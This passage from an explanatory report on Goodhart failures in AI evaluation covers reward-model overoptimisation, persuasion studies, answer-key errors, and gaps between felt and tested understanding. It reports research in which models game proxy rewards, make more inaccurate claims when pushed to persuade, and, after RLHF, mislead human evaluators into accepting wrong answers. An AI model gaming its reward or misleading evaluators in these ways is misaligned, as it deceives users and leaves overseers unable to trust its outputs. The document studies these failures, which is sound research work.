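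On a single question, the gold score can fall and then rise again while the proxy score keeps rising, a pattern that averages can obscure. One riddle in the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 answers was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

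The gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one, so a proxy that imitated it perfectly would also have chosen the pothole. The scaling laws leave out such errors because they treat the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

### Refreshing the reward model

The usual defence against extremal failure is to collect new ratings on the optimised system's answers and retrain the reward model, so that the answers are back within the range it has seen. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning implies if developers do this in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

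d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing the model thus adds βd log k to the gold score. It doesn't change the α term, so regressional failure is as large as before. Under the formula, the peak is also k times higher and k times further away. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some number of rounds. They also assume that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round can be added together.

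In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once divergence passed about 200 nats and ended below its starting value. When each round restarted from the original model, by the fourth round the score stayed positive even at high divergence. But the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained with every method they tried.

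The best refresh procedure trained each new reward model on all the ratings collected so far and restarted the language model from its original version. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, a model that had already overoptimised often failed to recover. Because the best procedure restarts the model each time, its distances do not add up as the formula assumes, so the plateau does not directly refute the formula. The plateau still suggests that developers should not count on gains proportional to k.

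Refreshing a proxy can also fail to prevent overoptimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy learned to predict an expert model's numerical scores. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but training overoptimised against it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust. For the explaining tool, this is a reason to ask some readers what they found unclear as well as how they would rate the page.

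### What later work revises

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they found no clean law for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak scores, against 57.1 per cent for growth in proportion to M. A plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

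The theory behind the law sets two limits on how much a system can gain, and the smaller one applies. The first limit depends on the number of comparisons. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and contains no information about any others. At best, a system can pick the top one of those answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 40 per cent, even if every comparison is relevant to the question. The second limit depends on divergence, because a system within K nats of the original can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations.

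How strongly to optimise therefore depends on how much data is available. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Their experiments went up to n = 8,192 and, like Gao and colleagues', used a reward model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues did not test the law with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxy.

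Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible curves: the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the outset, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always overstates the true reward by the same constant. The proxy still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n can only help. Developers therefore need to know how errors relate to the features that optimisation favours, which they can't learn from the average size of the errors.

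Researchers also disagree about whether more capable systems make the problem worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that they do in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A reward model compresses many aspects of quality into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score, and a stronger system is better at finding the easier way to earn it. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect when they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly unchanged. But they compared only two sizes and warned that neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, so their result is weak evidence about today's systems.

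### Persuasion and accuracy

The claim-counting example has a close counterpart in experiments with people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In the main conditions, participants discussed an issue with a language model instructed to persuade them of a given position. They rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The study used 17 base models (19 according to the abstract), including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

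Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations and used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of those claims. On a subset, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not.

The researchers tried to increase persuasion partly by prompting models with one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective strategy, providing facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, but the share of accurate claims dropped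 from 78 to 62 per cent. For GPT-4.5 it dropped from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

The other way was to train a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. On open models with only generic chat training, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The effect on accuracy is small, but the system was only lightly optimised, since best-of-12 amounts to at most 1.57 nats per reply.

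Both methods raised information density and lowered accuracy. Changing the instructions, which is an intervention, produced the large drops in accuracy, while selecting among drafts produced only a small one. The trade-off is not universal. Among models with the same chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points but had no clear effect on persuasion.

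The false claims themselves do not seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product, as the extremal account would predict. Optimisation leads the model to make more claims, including some it cannot get right.

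The figures for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training fit a gradual version of this account. Their conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent across all conditions. These averages imply that roughly a third of the 16.5 additional claims were wrong. Listeners heard more true claims as well as more false ones, so whether they ended up better informed depends on how much harm a false claim does, which the experiments did not measure.

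Hackenburg and colleagues set out to study persuasion, and the systems did persuade people. Persuasion would become a Goodhart failure if the developers of an explaining tool treated a change of mind as a sign of learning, or if readers gave higher ratings to explanations packed with claims. The tool would then be under the same pressure to add claims, even if nobody had intended it to persuade.

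### Wrong answers in the key

Developers can try to avoid these problems by scoring accuracy against an answer key instead of people's reactions, but keys contain mistakes. Suppose each question has one right answer and a share e of the key is wrong. A system that answers every question correctly loses credit on the miskeyed ones and scores 1 − e. To score any higher, a system has to give some of the key's wrong answers.

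A higher score is possible only if the system reproduces errors in the key. Let r be the share of all questions on which it does so. Its score M is then at most (1 − e) + r, which means that r is at least M − (1 − e). All of those answers are false, so the system's true accuracy G satisfies

G ≤ 1 − r ≤ 2 − e − M.

With e = 0.06, a flawless system scores 94 per cent. A system that scores 97 per cent has reproduced errors on at least 3 per cent of the questions, so its true accuracy is at most 97 per cent. A system that scores 100 per cent has a true accuracy of exactly 94 per cent. As the score rises to 94 per cent, true accuracy can rise with it to 100 per cent, but each further point on the score lowers the highest possible accuracy by a point.

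A system can reproduce errors in the answer key because the test questions and key were in its training data, or because it shares a misconception with whoever wrote the key. Developers who keep tuning until the score stops rising will favour both kinds of system. A score below the ceiling of 1 − e does not show that a system has avoided these errors, because that score can include reproduced errors too.

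Wrong labels are less of a problem when a reward model learns from many comparisons. In the noisy version of Aouad and colleagues' experiment, 33.6 per cent of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, yet peak scores grew with the amount of data much as they did without the noise. The errors were random, so they partly cancelled out. A benchmark usually has only one answer-key entry for each question, so other entries can't offset a mistake in it.

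Audits are the remedy, but they have to be large to locate the ceiling precisely. If auditors recheck 200 randomly chosen questions and find 12 wrong entries, the best estimate of e is 6 per cent, but anything from about 3 to 9 per cent is plausible. The ceiling could be anywhere between 91 and 97 per cent, so a score of 95 per cent could be above or below it. Correcting the answer key also changes the metric, as happened in 2026 when the research institute Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. A system may score higher on a corrected version only because it was right where the old key was wrong.

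Auditors can save effort by rechecking only the questions that strong systems appear to get wrong. This finds errors in the answer key that the systems contradict, but it misses the errors they reproduce, which are the ones that raise a score above the ceiling.

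## Causal failure in measures of understanding

Noise and extrapolation can mislead developers who only choose among existing drafts. Causal failure begins when they change the drafts to raise the score. Readers who understand an explanation usually feel that they do, and can usually answer questions about it. But easy prose or a finished piece of work can also produce that feeling. A tool that acts on those other causes makes readers feel that they understand more, while their ability to answer questions stays the same or declines.

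### The feeling and the ability

Psychologists had distinguished feeling that one understands something from actually understanding it well before AI systems started explaining things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. In the first of twelve studies, 16 graduate students at Yale rated their understanding of 48 devices on a seven-point scale, wrote out step by step how four of them work, and then rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings of factual knowledge fell less, and ratings of procedures and film plots hardly fell at all. One of their explanations is that people mistake what they can work out when the device is in front of them for what they know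 from memory. Someone who rates an explanation of the minimum-wage dispute while the text is still on the screen is in a similar position.

Teaching methods can push students' feeling of learning and their actual learning in opposite directions, as Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019). They taught 149 physics students at Harvard one topic by polished lecture and another by active learning, in which students attempted problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. Two groups took the methods in opposite orders, so each topic was taught both ways with the same content. After the active class, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test, but their ratings of how much they had learned were 0.56 standard deviations lower. Struggling with the problems helped students learn, but they took the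 struggle as a sign that they were learning badly. A university that used these ratings to choose between the two methods would have picked the lecture.

### A rating with two causes

A small model shows how a rating can predict understanding well and still be useless as a target. Let U be a reader's understanding and F the ease of the text, each measured in standard deviations across ordinary drafts. Drafts that get the dispute straight also tend to read well, so suppose that U and F have a correlation of 0.5. The rating is

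R = U + F + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of one and is independent of the rest. The variance of R is then 4, its covariance with U is 1.5, and its correlation with U is 0.75. The rating is therefore a better guide than the quiz that correlated 0.6 with understanding. If all the variables are normal, picking the best of 16 drafts by rating raises understanding by 0.75 × 1.77, or 1.33 standard deviations.

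Now the developers polish every draft without changing the content, which raises F by 2 and ratings by 2 points. In the old data, each extra rating point went with 0.375 more understanding, so the developers expect a gain of 0.75. The actual gain is zero, because ease accompanied understanding but did not cause it.

Developers would not detect the problem by checking the correlation again. It is still 0.75 among the polished drafts, because the polish added the same amount to each, and the rating ranks the new drafts as well as it ranked the old ones. Only comparisons between old and new drafts are wrong, but developers use those comparisons to decide whether a redesign worked. The correlation does fall if the amount of polish varies from draft to draft regardless of content. It drops to 0.41 if F has a standard deviation of 2 and no relation to U.

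The outcome is worse when the ease comes from sparing readers work that would have taught them something. Suppose that each unit of effort removed raises F by 1 and lowers U by 0.3. Removing two units then raises the rating by 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points, while understanding falls by 0.6. The physics classes showed this pattern, with the lecture removing the effort.

All three of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal subtypes can occur here. Adding the line "You now know the main positions in this debate" is an intermediary intervention, because it acts directly on the feeling of understanding. Prior knowledge is a shared cause, because it raises both ratings and test scores. If the tool steers readers towards disputes they already know well, both numbers go up although nobody has learned more from the explanations. Developers can manipulate the metric just by moving the rating question. Rozenblit and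 Keil's results imply that readers will give higher ratings before they try to explain the dispute in their own words than afterwards, so putting the question first raises the score without changing the explanation.

### Assistants that give the whole answer

Recent experiments with AI systems have looked for the same divergence. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four assistants. The standard assistant gave a single comprehensive answer. Of the other three, one asked users to explain the answer back, another presented counterarguments, and the third guided them with hints. Participants used their assistant to learn an academic concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question,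 which a researcher graded against a fixed scheme.

Users of the standard assistant scored lowest of the four groups on both the concept (1.90 out of 3) and the puzzle (1.40 out of 4). They rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65. Users who had to explain the answer back rated theirs lower, at 4.32, but scored 2.36 on the concept. A developer choosing between these two designs by self-rating would have kept the one whose users learned less.

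The statistical support is weaker than these averages suggest. The gap in grades on the concept was large (Cohen's d = 0.74, or 0.74 standard deviations) but not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the puzzle, only the hints clearly beat the standard assistant (d = 1.14). For the "understanding" questionnaire, Eleftheriou and colleagues report a significant overall difference between the four groups. But four of the six comparisons with the standard assistant listed beneath it have exactly the same figures as the comparisons of grades, so it is unclear whether these tests concern self-ratings or grades. The gap in self-ratings could still be due to chance. The three redesigned assistants also gave shorter answers and offered summaries and quizzes, any of which might have helped. The study fits the older findings, but on its own it is weak evidence that complete answers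 inflate the feeling of understanding.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports firmer numbers from a much larger field experiment, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without aids. Each class practised with textbooks and notes, a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4, or a guarded version of that assistant. The guarded version had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but withhold answers.

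| | Textbooks and notes | Unguarded assistant | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score without aids | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| Students' view of their exam performance, compared with the textbook group | – | No worse | Better |

Each AI group's score is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's assistant. The unguarded assistant raised practice scores by 48 per cent and cut exam scores by 17 per cent. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and had no detectable effect on the exam. Both groups overestimated how much the AI had helped them. Students with the unguarded assistant did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

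Bastani and colleagues conclude that the unguarded assistant did harm mainly because students relied on it for answers and skipped the thinking that practice is for. They also considered whether it might have taught students wrong methods, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time when asked outright for the answer. But exam scores did not fall noticeably further on the problems where it made more logical errors.

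### Finished work

The practice scores in that experiment are a measure of understanding, and the most natural one for a tutoring company to collect. Without AI, a student who solves the practice problems probably understands them, and solving them also builds understanding. The AI tutors gave students solutions or most of the steps, so scores rose without a matching gain in understanding. Practice scores correctly ranked the guarded tutor above the unguarded one. They also ranked both above the textbook, but the exam results contradicted this for the unguarded tutor and didn't support it for the guarded one. The guardrails prevented the loss of learning, but the gap between practice and exam performance was wider with them than without them.

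Adults learning to program show a similar split. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance, then quizzed them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67 per cent (d = 0.74). The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager who saw only the completed tasks and the times would have had almost no sign of the 17-point gap in quiz scores.

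*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand what they have just made, which is different from learning a new library. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, a language model generated twelve questions about each student's own code, and the students answered without access to their files.

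| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The agent group finished the page faster and met more of its requirements, yet did worse on three of the four kinds of question. The largest gap by far was in recognising one's own snippets, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This mostly tests memory. The agent users had never typed the code, and a person can understand how a page works without remembering which of two equivalent versions they submitted. The question about the purpose of a piece of code is a better test of understanding, and the gap there was still large. The groups were level on predicting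 the effect of a change, which arguably requires the most understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users do understand how the page behaves without understanding the code.

The same experiment shows how a tool can make the quality of students' work a poor indicator of their understanding. In the chatbot group, students who had scored higher on a background quiz built better pages. In the agent group, the background score made no difference to page quality because nearly everyone's page was good. The background score still predicted comprehension in both groups. A teacher can normally infer understanding from the quality of the work because skill drives both. This inference failed when the agent produced good pages regardless of the student's skill. Adding the page's score to a statistical model that already included background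 and type of tool increased the explained share of variation in comprehension only from 40 to 42 per cent.

Whether the missing understanding matters depends on what the students do next. When all of them had to extend their pages using only the chatbot, the agent group did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the agent users' better starting code, which offset their weaker understanding of it. A developer who measured understanding only by success on the follow-up task would have missed the difference.

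### When self-ratings do track understanding

The students with the coding agent agreed less than the chatbot group that they understood how their code worked, and across both groups self-rated understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in the comprehension score. The coding agent students were right to feel they understood less, which counts against the claim that getting finished work from a tool always inflates the feeling of understanding. One plausible reason is that they knew they had not written the code, which was an obvious cue. Someone reading a clear explanation has no such cue, because reading feels the same whether or not the reader will remember the content.

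Participants rated their own understanding accurately but still preferred the agent. When asked how they would like to work on new tasks, even the chatbot group rated the agent at 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot at 2.7. Tuning a tool on user preference would therefore lead developers away from supporting understanding, even if every user judged their own understanding well.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, offer more evidence for self-ratings. Their 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short program by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and timed the search for them. After adjustment for experience and other differences, participants took 32.5 seconds per error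 in the code they had written by hand, 41.6 in the code they had produced with the assistant, and 87.2 in the code they had never seen.

Before the search, 33 participants rated how well they understood the two programs they had produced. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with 19.6 per cent less time per error (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 35 per cent), so the ratings contained real information about performance, although the estimate is imprecise. Many ratings were already at the top of the scale. Of the 33 participants, 24 gave their handwritten code the highest rating and 17 gave it to the generated code. Eighteen rated the two programs equally, so they could not have used these ratings to decide which one needed a closer look.

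Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to tag excerpts from community conversations by theme, with or without suggestions from a language model. In the main experiment, people who saw suggestions reported understanding the task and the community's concerns better, with small to medium effects. To check whether their actual understanding had fallen, the researchers included questions on which earlier annotators had largely agreed. People failed 11.6 per cent of these checks across all conditions, and the suggestions made no significant difference to the failure rate.

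This result rules out a collapse in understanding, but not much else. By design, each condition had about 50 annotators with two checks each, so the study could easily have missed even a doubling of the failure rate. The checks were also easy, since the researchers had chosen them to catch people who had not grasped the task at all. The data are consistent with the suggestions raising the feeling of understanding while leaving understanding unchanged, but also with the suggestions teaching people something about the community that the checks did not cover.

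AI help can also raise tested learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though learning gains did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hint. In the model above, making a text easier can raise U when the difficulty it removes was hindering learning. Finding out whether a particular change does this requires testing people, not asking them how they feel.

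None of these experiments tuned a tool on users' self-ratings, so when Oertel and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues found that self-ratings carried information, nobody had been trying to raise them. Causal failure presupposes that a rating is informative at first, because developers would have no reason to adopt one that predicted nothing. The findings support using self-ratings as an occasional check. They don't show how long self-ratings would stay informative during months of redesign aimed at raising them, and the physics classes give some reason to expect that they would become less so.

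### Does a quiz escape the problem?

A quiz removes the easiest ways to raise a score. Polished prose and a reassuring last line can change how readers feel, but they don't supply the answer to a question about employment effects. Readers can still answer correctly for reasons other than understanding, such as remembering the wording or having practiced that type of question. Schools have decades of experience with people raising scores in these ways.

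In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Lorrie Shepard studied a large school district that had used the same commercial test for years before switching to a competing one. Third-grade mathematics scores immediately fell by about half a school year and returned to their old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, whose pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when it was the official test. Teachers had prepared pupils for whichever test was in use, and much of the apparent gain did not carry over to a different test of the same subject.

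In *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron compared Kentucky's own test, which brought schools rewards and penalties, with a national test that had no consequences for them. Over two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on the national test.

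Koretz starts from the fact that a test samples a small part of a subject. Teachers can raise scores by teaching more or better, which produces real learning. They can also shift time from untested topics to tested ones, or coach pupils on quirks of the questions. Shifting time teaches pupils the tested topics, so the scores accurately reflect their knowledge of those topics but no longer indicate how well they know the rest of the subject. Coaching resembles an intermediary intervention because it acts on the step between knowing something and giving the right answer. A school that alters the answer sheets is manipulating the metric.

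An explaining tool can shift its coverage towards tested material without anyone intending it. Suppose there are 40 things worth knowing about the minimum-wage dispute, an explanation can convey ten of them, and a fixed quiz asks about five. A draft that covers ten points at random teaches 25 per cent of the subject and scores 25 per cent on the quiz on average. If the developers tune the tool on quiz scores, it will gradually favour drafts that cover the five tested points, even though it has no access to the questions. Eventually every draft covers those five and five others. The quiz score is now 100 per cent, but readers still learn 25 per cent of the subject. If the tool then uses all its space to drill the five tested points, the score stays at 100 per cent while the share learned drops to 12.5 per cent.

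Hardly anyone was preparing for the quizzes in the experiments, an advantage that a permanent metric would lose. Balepur and colleagues did not tell students that questions about their code were coming, and Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their study until the end so that participants would not examine the code unusually closely. Bastani and colleagues' students knew about their exam. The exam was lenient because every problem closely resembled a practice problem, yet the large gains students made while practicing with the guarded tutor did not carry over to it.

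A test can remain a valid measure even when people know about it. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who handed part of a task to a device did worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost vanished when participants knew about the test in advance, even though they still had to use the device. Readers who expect a quiz may likewise read more carefully, so that their understanding rises along with their scores. The main danger is that the tool adapts to the particular questions, which readers cannot do if they have never seen them. Developers can measure this adaptation with the method Koretz and his colleagues used, by giving some readers a different quiz on the same subject that was not used in the tuning. If scores have risen by 30 points on the tuned quiz and by 10 on the new one, about two thirds of the improvement is specific to the questions.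 This comparison assumes that readers answer without an AI system.

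## Causal failure in measures of trust and perceived accuracy

People who cannot check an answer have to decide how far to trust it, so developers of tools that answer questions or check facts often measure trust, or how often people judge an answer to be correct. Both measures correlate somewhat with accuracy, because accurate tools tend to earn trust. But trust also depends on an answer's citations, length and tone, much as the feeling of understanding depends on how easy the prose is to read. Developers can change all of these without making the tool more accurate.

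### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a tool and accept the risk that it is wrong. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, mainly its competence and reliability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the tool's advice. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) takes these distinctions from research on automation, where designers try to prevent both over-reliance (treating the system as an authority) and under-reliance (discounting useful advice). Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do.

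Ordinary users find it hard to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 AI predictions of whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was, and they could earn a bonus for estimating its quality well. They barely distinguished between the three. A developer who asks users "How accurate was this answer?" is therefore probably collecting another trust rating. Over the 15 cases, participants never learned the correct diagnoses, and their judgements did not become better calibrated.

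Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts that studies measure in largely the same way. Studies have used how often users agree with and follow an AI system as a sign of both. Researchers typically test appropriate trust by varying how trustworthy a system is and checking whether reliance changes with it. A team that reports better-calibrated trust and more appropriate reliance may therefore be reporting one change twice. Counting how often users follow a system also can't distinguish those who trust it from those who follow it because checking would take too long.

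### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Suppose a fact-checking tool labels 100 public claims "true" or "false" and gets 80 right. Its developers then add a confident opening line and citations to every verdict, without changing any of the verdicts.

| | Old page: accepted | Old page: rejected | New page: accepted | New page: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts (80) | 60 | 20 | 76 | 4 |
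| Wrong verdicts (20) | 8 | 12 | 18 | 2 |

The over-reliance rate, O, is the share of wrong verdicts that readers accept. It rises from 8/20, or 40 per cent, to 90 per cent. The under-reliance rate, U, is the share of right verdicts that readers reject, and it falls from 20/80, or 25 per cent, to 5 per cent.

Overall acceptance climbs from 68 to 94 per cent, and a trust rating would presumably climb with it. A more careful team might count both accepted right verdicts and rejected wrong ones as successes. This pooled score also rises, from 72 to 78 per cent, although readers have almost stopped telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They accepted right verdicts 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones on the old page, but only 5 points more often on the new one. Readers who accepted every verdict would score 80 per cent.

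The improvement is partly real. If rejecting a wrong verdict means believing the correct one, readers of the new page end up with six more correct beliefs per hundred claims. But they owe this to the tool's accuracy on these particular claims. With a tool of accuracy a, the pooled score is

a(1 − U) + (1 − a)(1 − O).

The redesign raised acceptance of right verdicts by 20 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 50, so it improves the pooled score only if 20a > 50(1 − a), where a is the tool's accuracy. This requires an accuracy above 71 per cent. On a harder topic, where the tool is right 60 per cent of the time, the same redesign would lower the pooled score from 69 to 61 per cent. Even at 80 per cent accuracy, if accepting a wrong verdict is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the redesign raises the total harm from 44 units to 58.

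### What raises trust without raising accuracy

A citation normally means that someone can check the claim, so it is a reasonable ground for trust until tools start adding citations to gain trust. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents about 24,000 conversations with AI models that search the web, and about 12,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Such votes can't show what caused the preference, but *Human Trust in AI Search* (Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on a large sample representative of the United States population. Links and citations increased trust in AI search results even when those links were wrong or invented. Highlighting the system's level of confidence reduced trust, whether that level was high or low.

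Sources can also protect readers. Kim and colleagues, discussed in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that explanations could increase reliance on AI answers, while sources could lead users to reject more of the incorrect ones. A source can help only if it is relevant to the claim and the user looks at it. Tuning a tool on trust ratings does not specifically reward such sources over ones that merely look impressive.

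Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. Wording can therefore improve or worsen calibration, but tuning a tool for higher user confidence rewards only wording that makes people surer.

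Even a feature intended to make users cautious can make them agree with an AI more often. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI model that was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. The shaded words increased agreement with the AI. The other two displays left agreement unchanged but made people less confident in their own answers, and the scores for each step also led people to do less checking themselves, such as searching the web. No display reliably improved the accuracy of people's answers. This may be partly because the questions were difficult and partly because half of the AI's answers were wrong, so agreeing more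 often with right and wrong answers alike would not help on balance.

AI assistants have also begun to ask clarifying questions before they answer. Zheng and colleagues tested how such questions affect users in a study of 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions, such as a budget limit. People who had answered the questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time examining the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss mistakes about something the questions had covered.

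Some of the extra satisfaction was deserved, because the recommendations used the preferences people had given. But answering a question about a preference does nothing to ensure that the assistant stays within a budget. The participants' general trust in the assistant did not change, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the shift in their behaviour.

Users can also give lower ratings to a design that works. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which prompting people to deliberate reduced over-reliance, but users rated these designs less favourably.

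### Training a model on approval

Researchers have also trained AI models to win approval and then tested whether people could still spot the models' mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with two open 7-billion-parameter models, which are small by 2026 standards, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

In the first task, a model read a story averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked programs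 with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63), while the programs' true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

After the models were trained, 35 experienced readers judged answers to the story questions. They could see the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions, produced by the models before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each output. The correctness of the outputs had barely changed after training.

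| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

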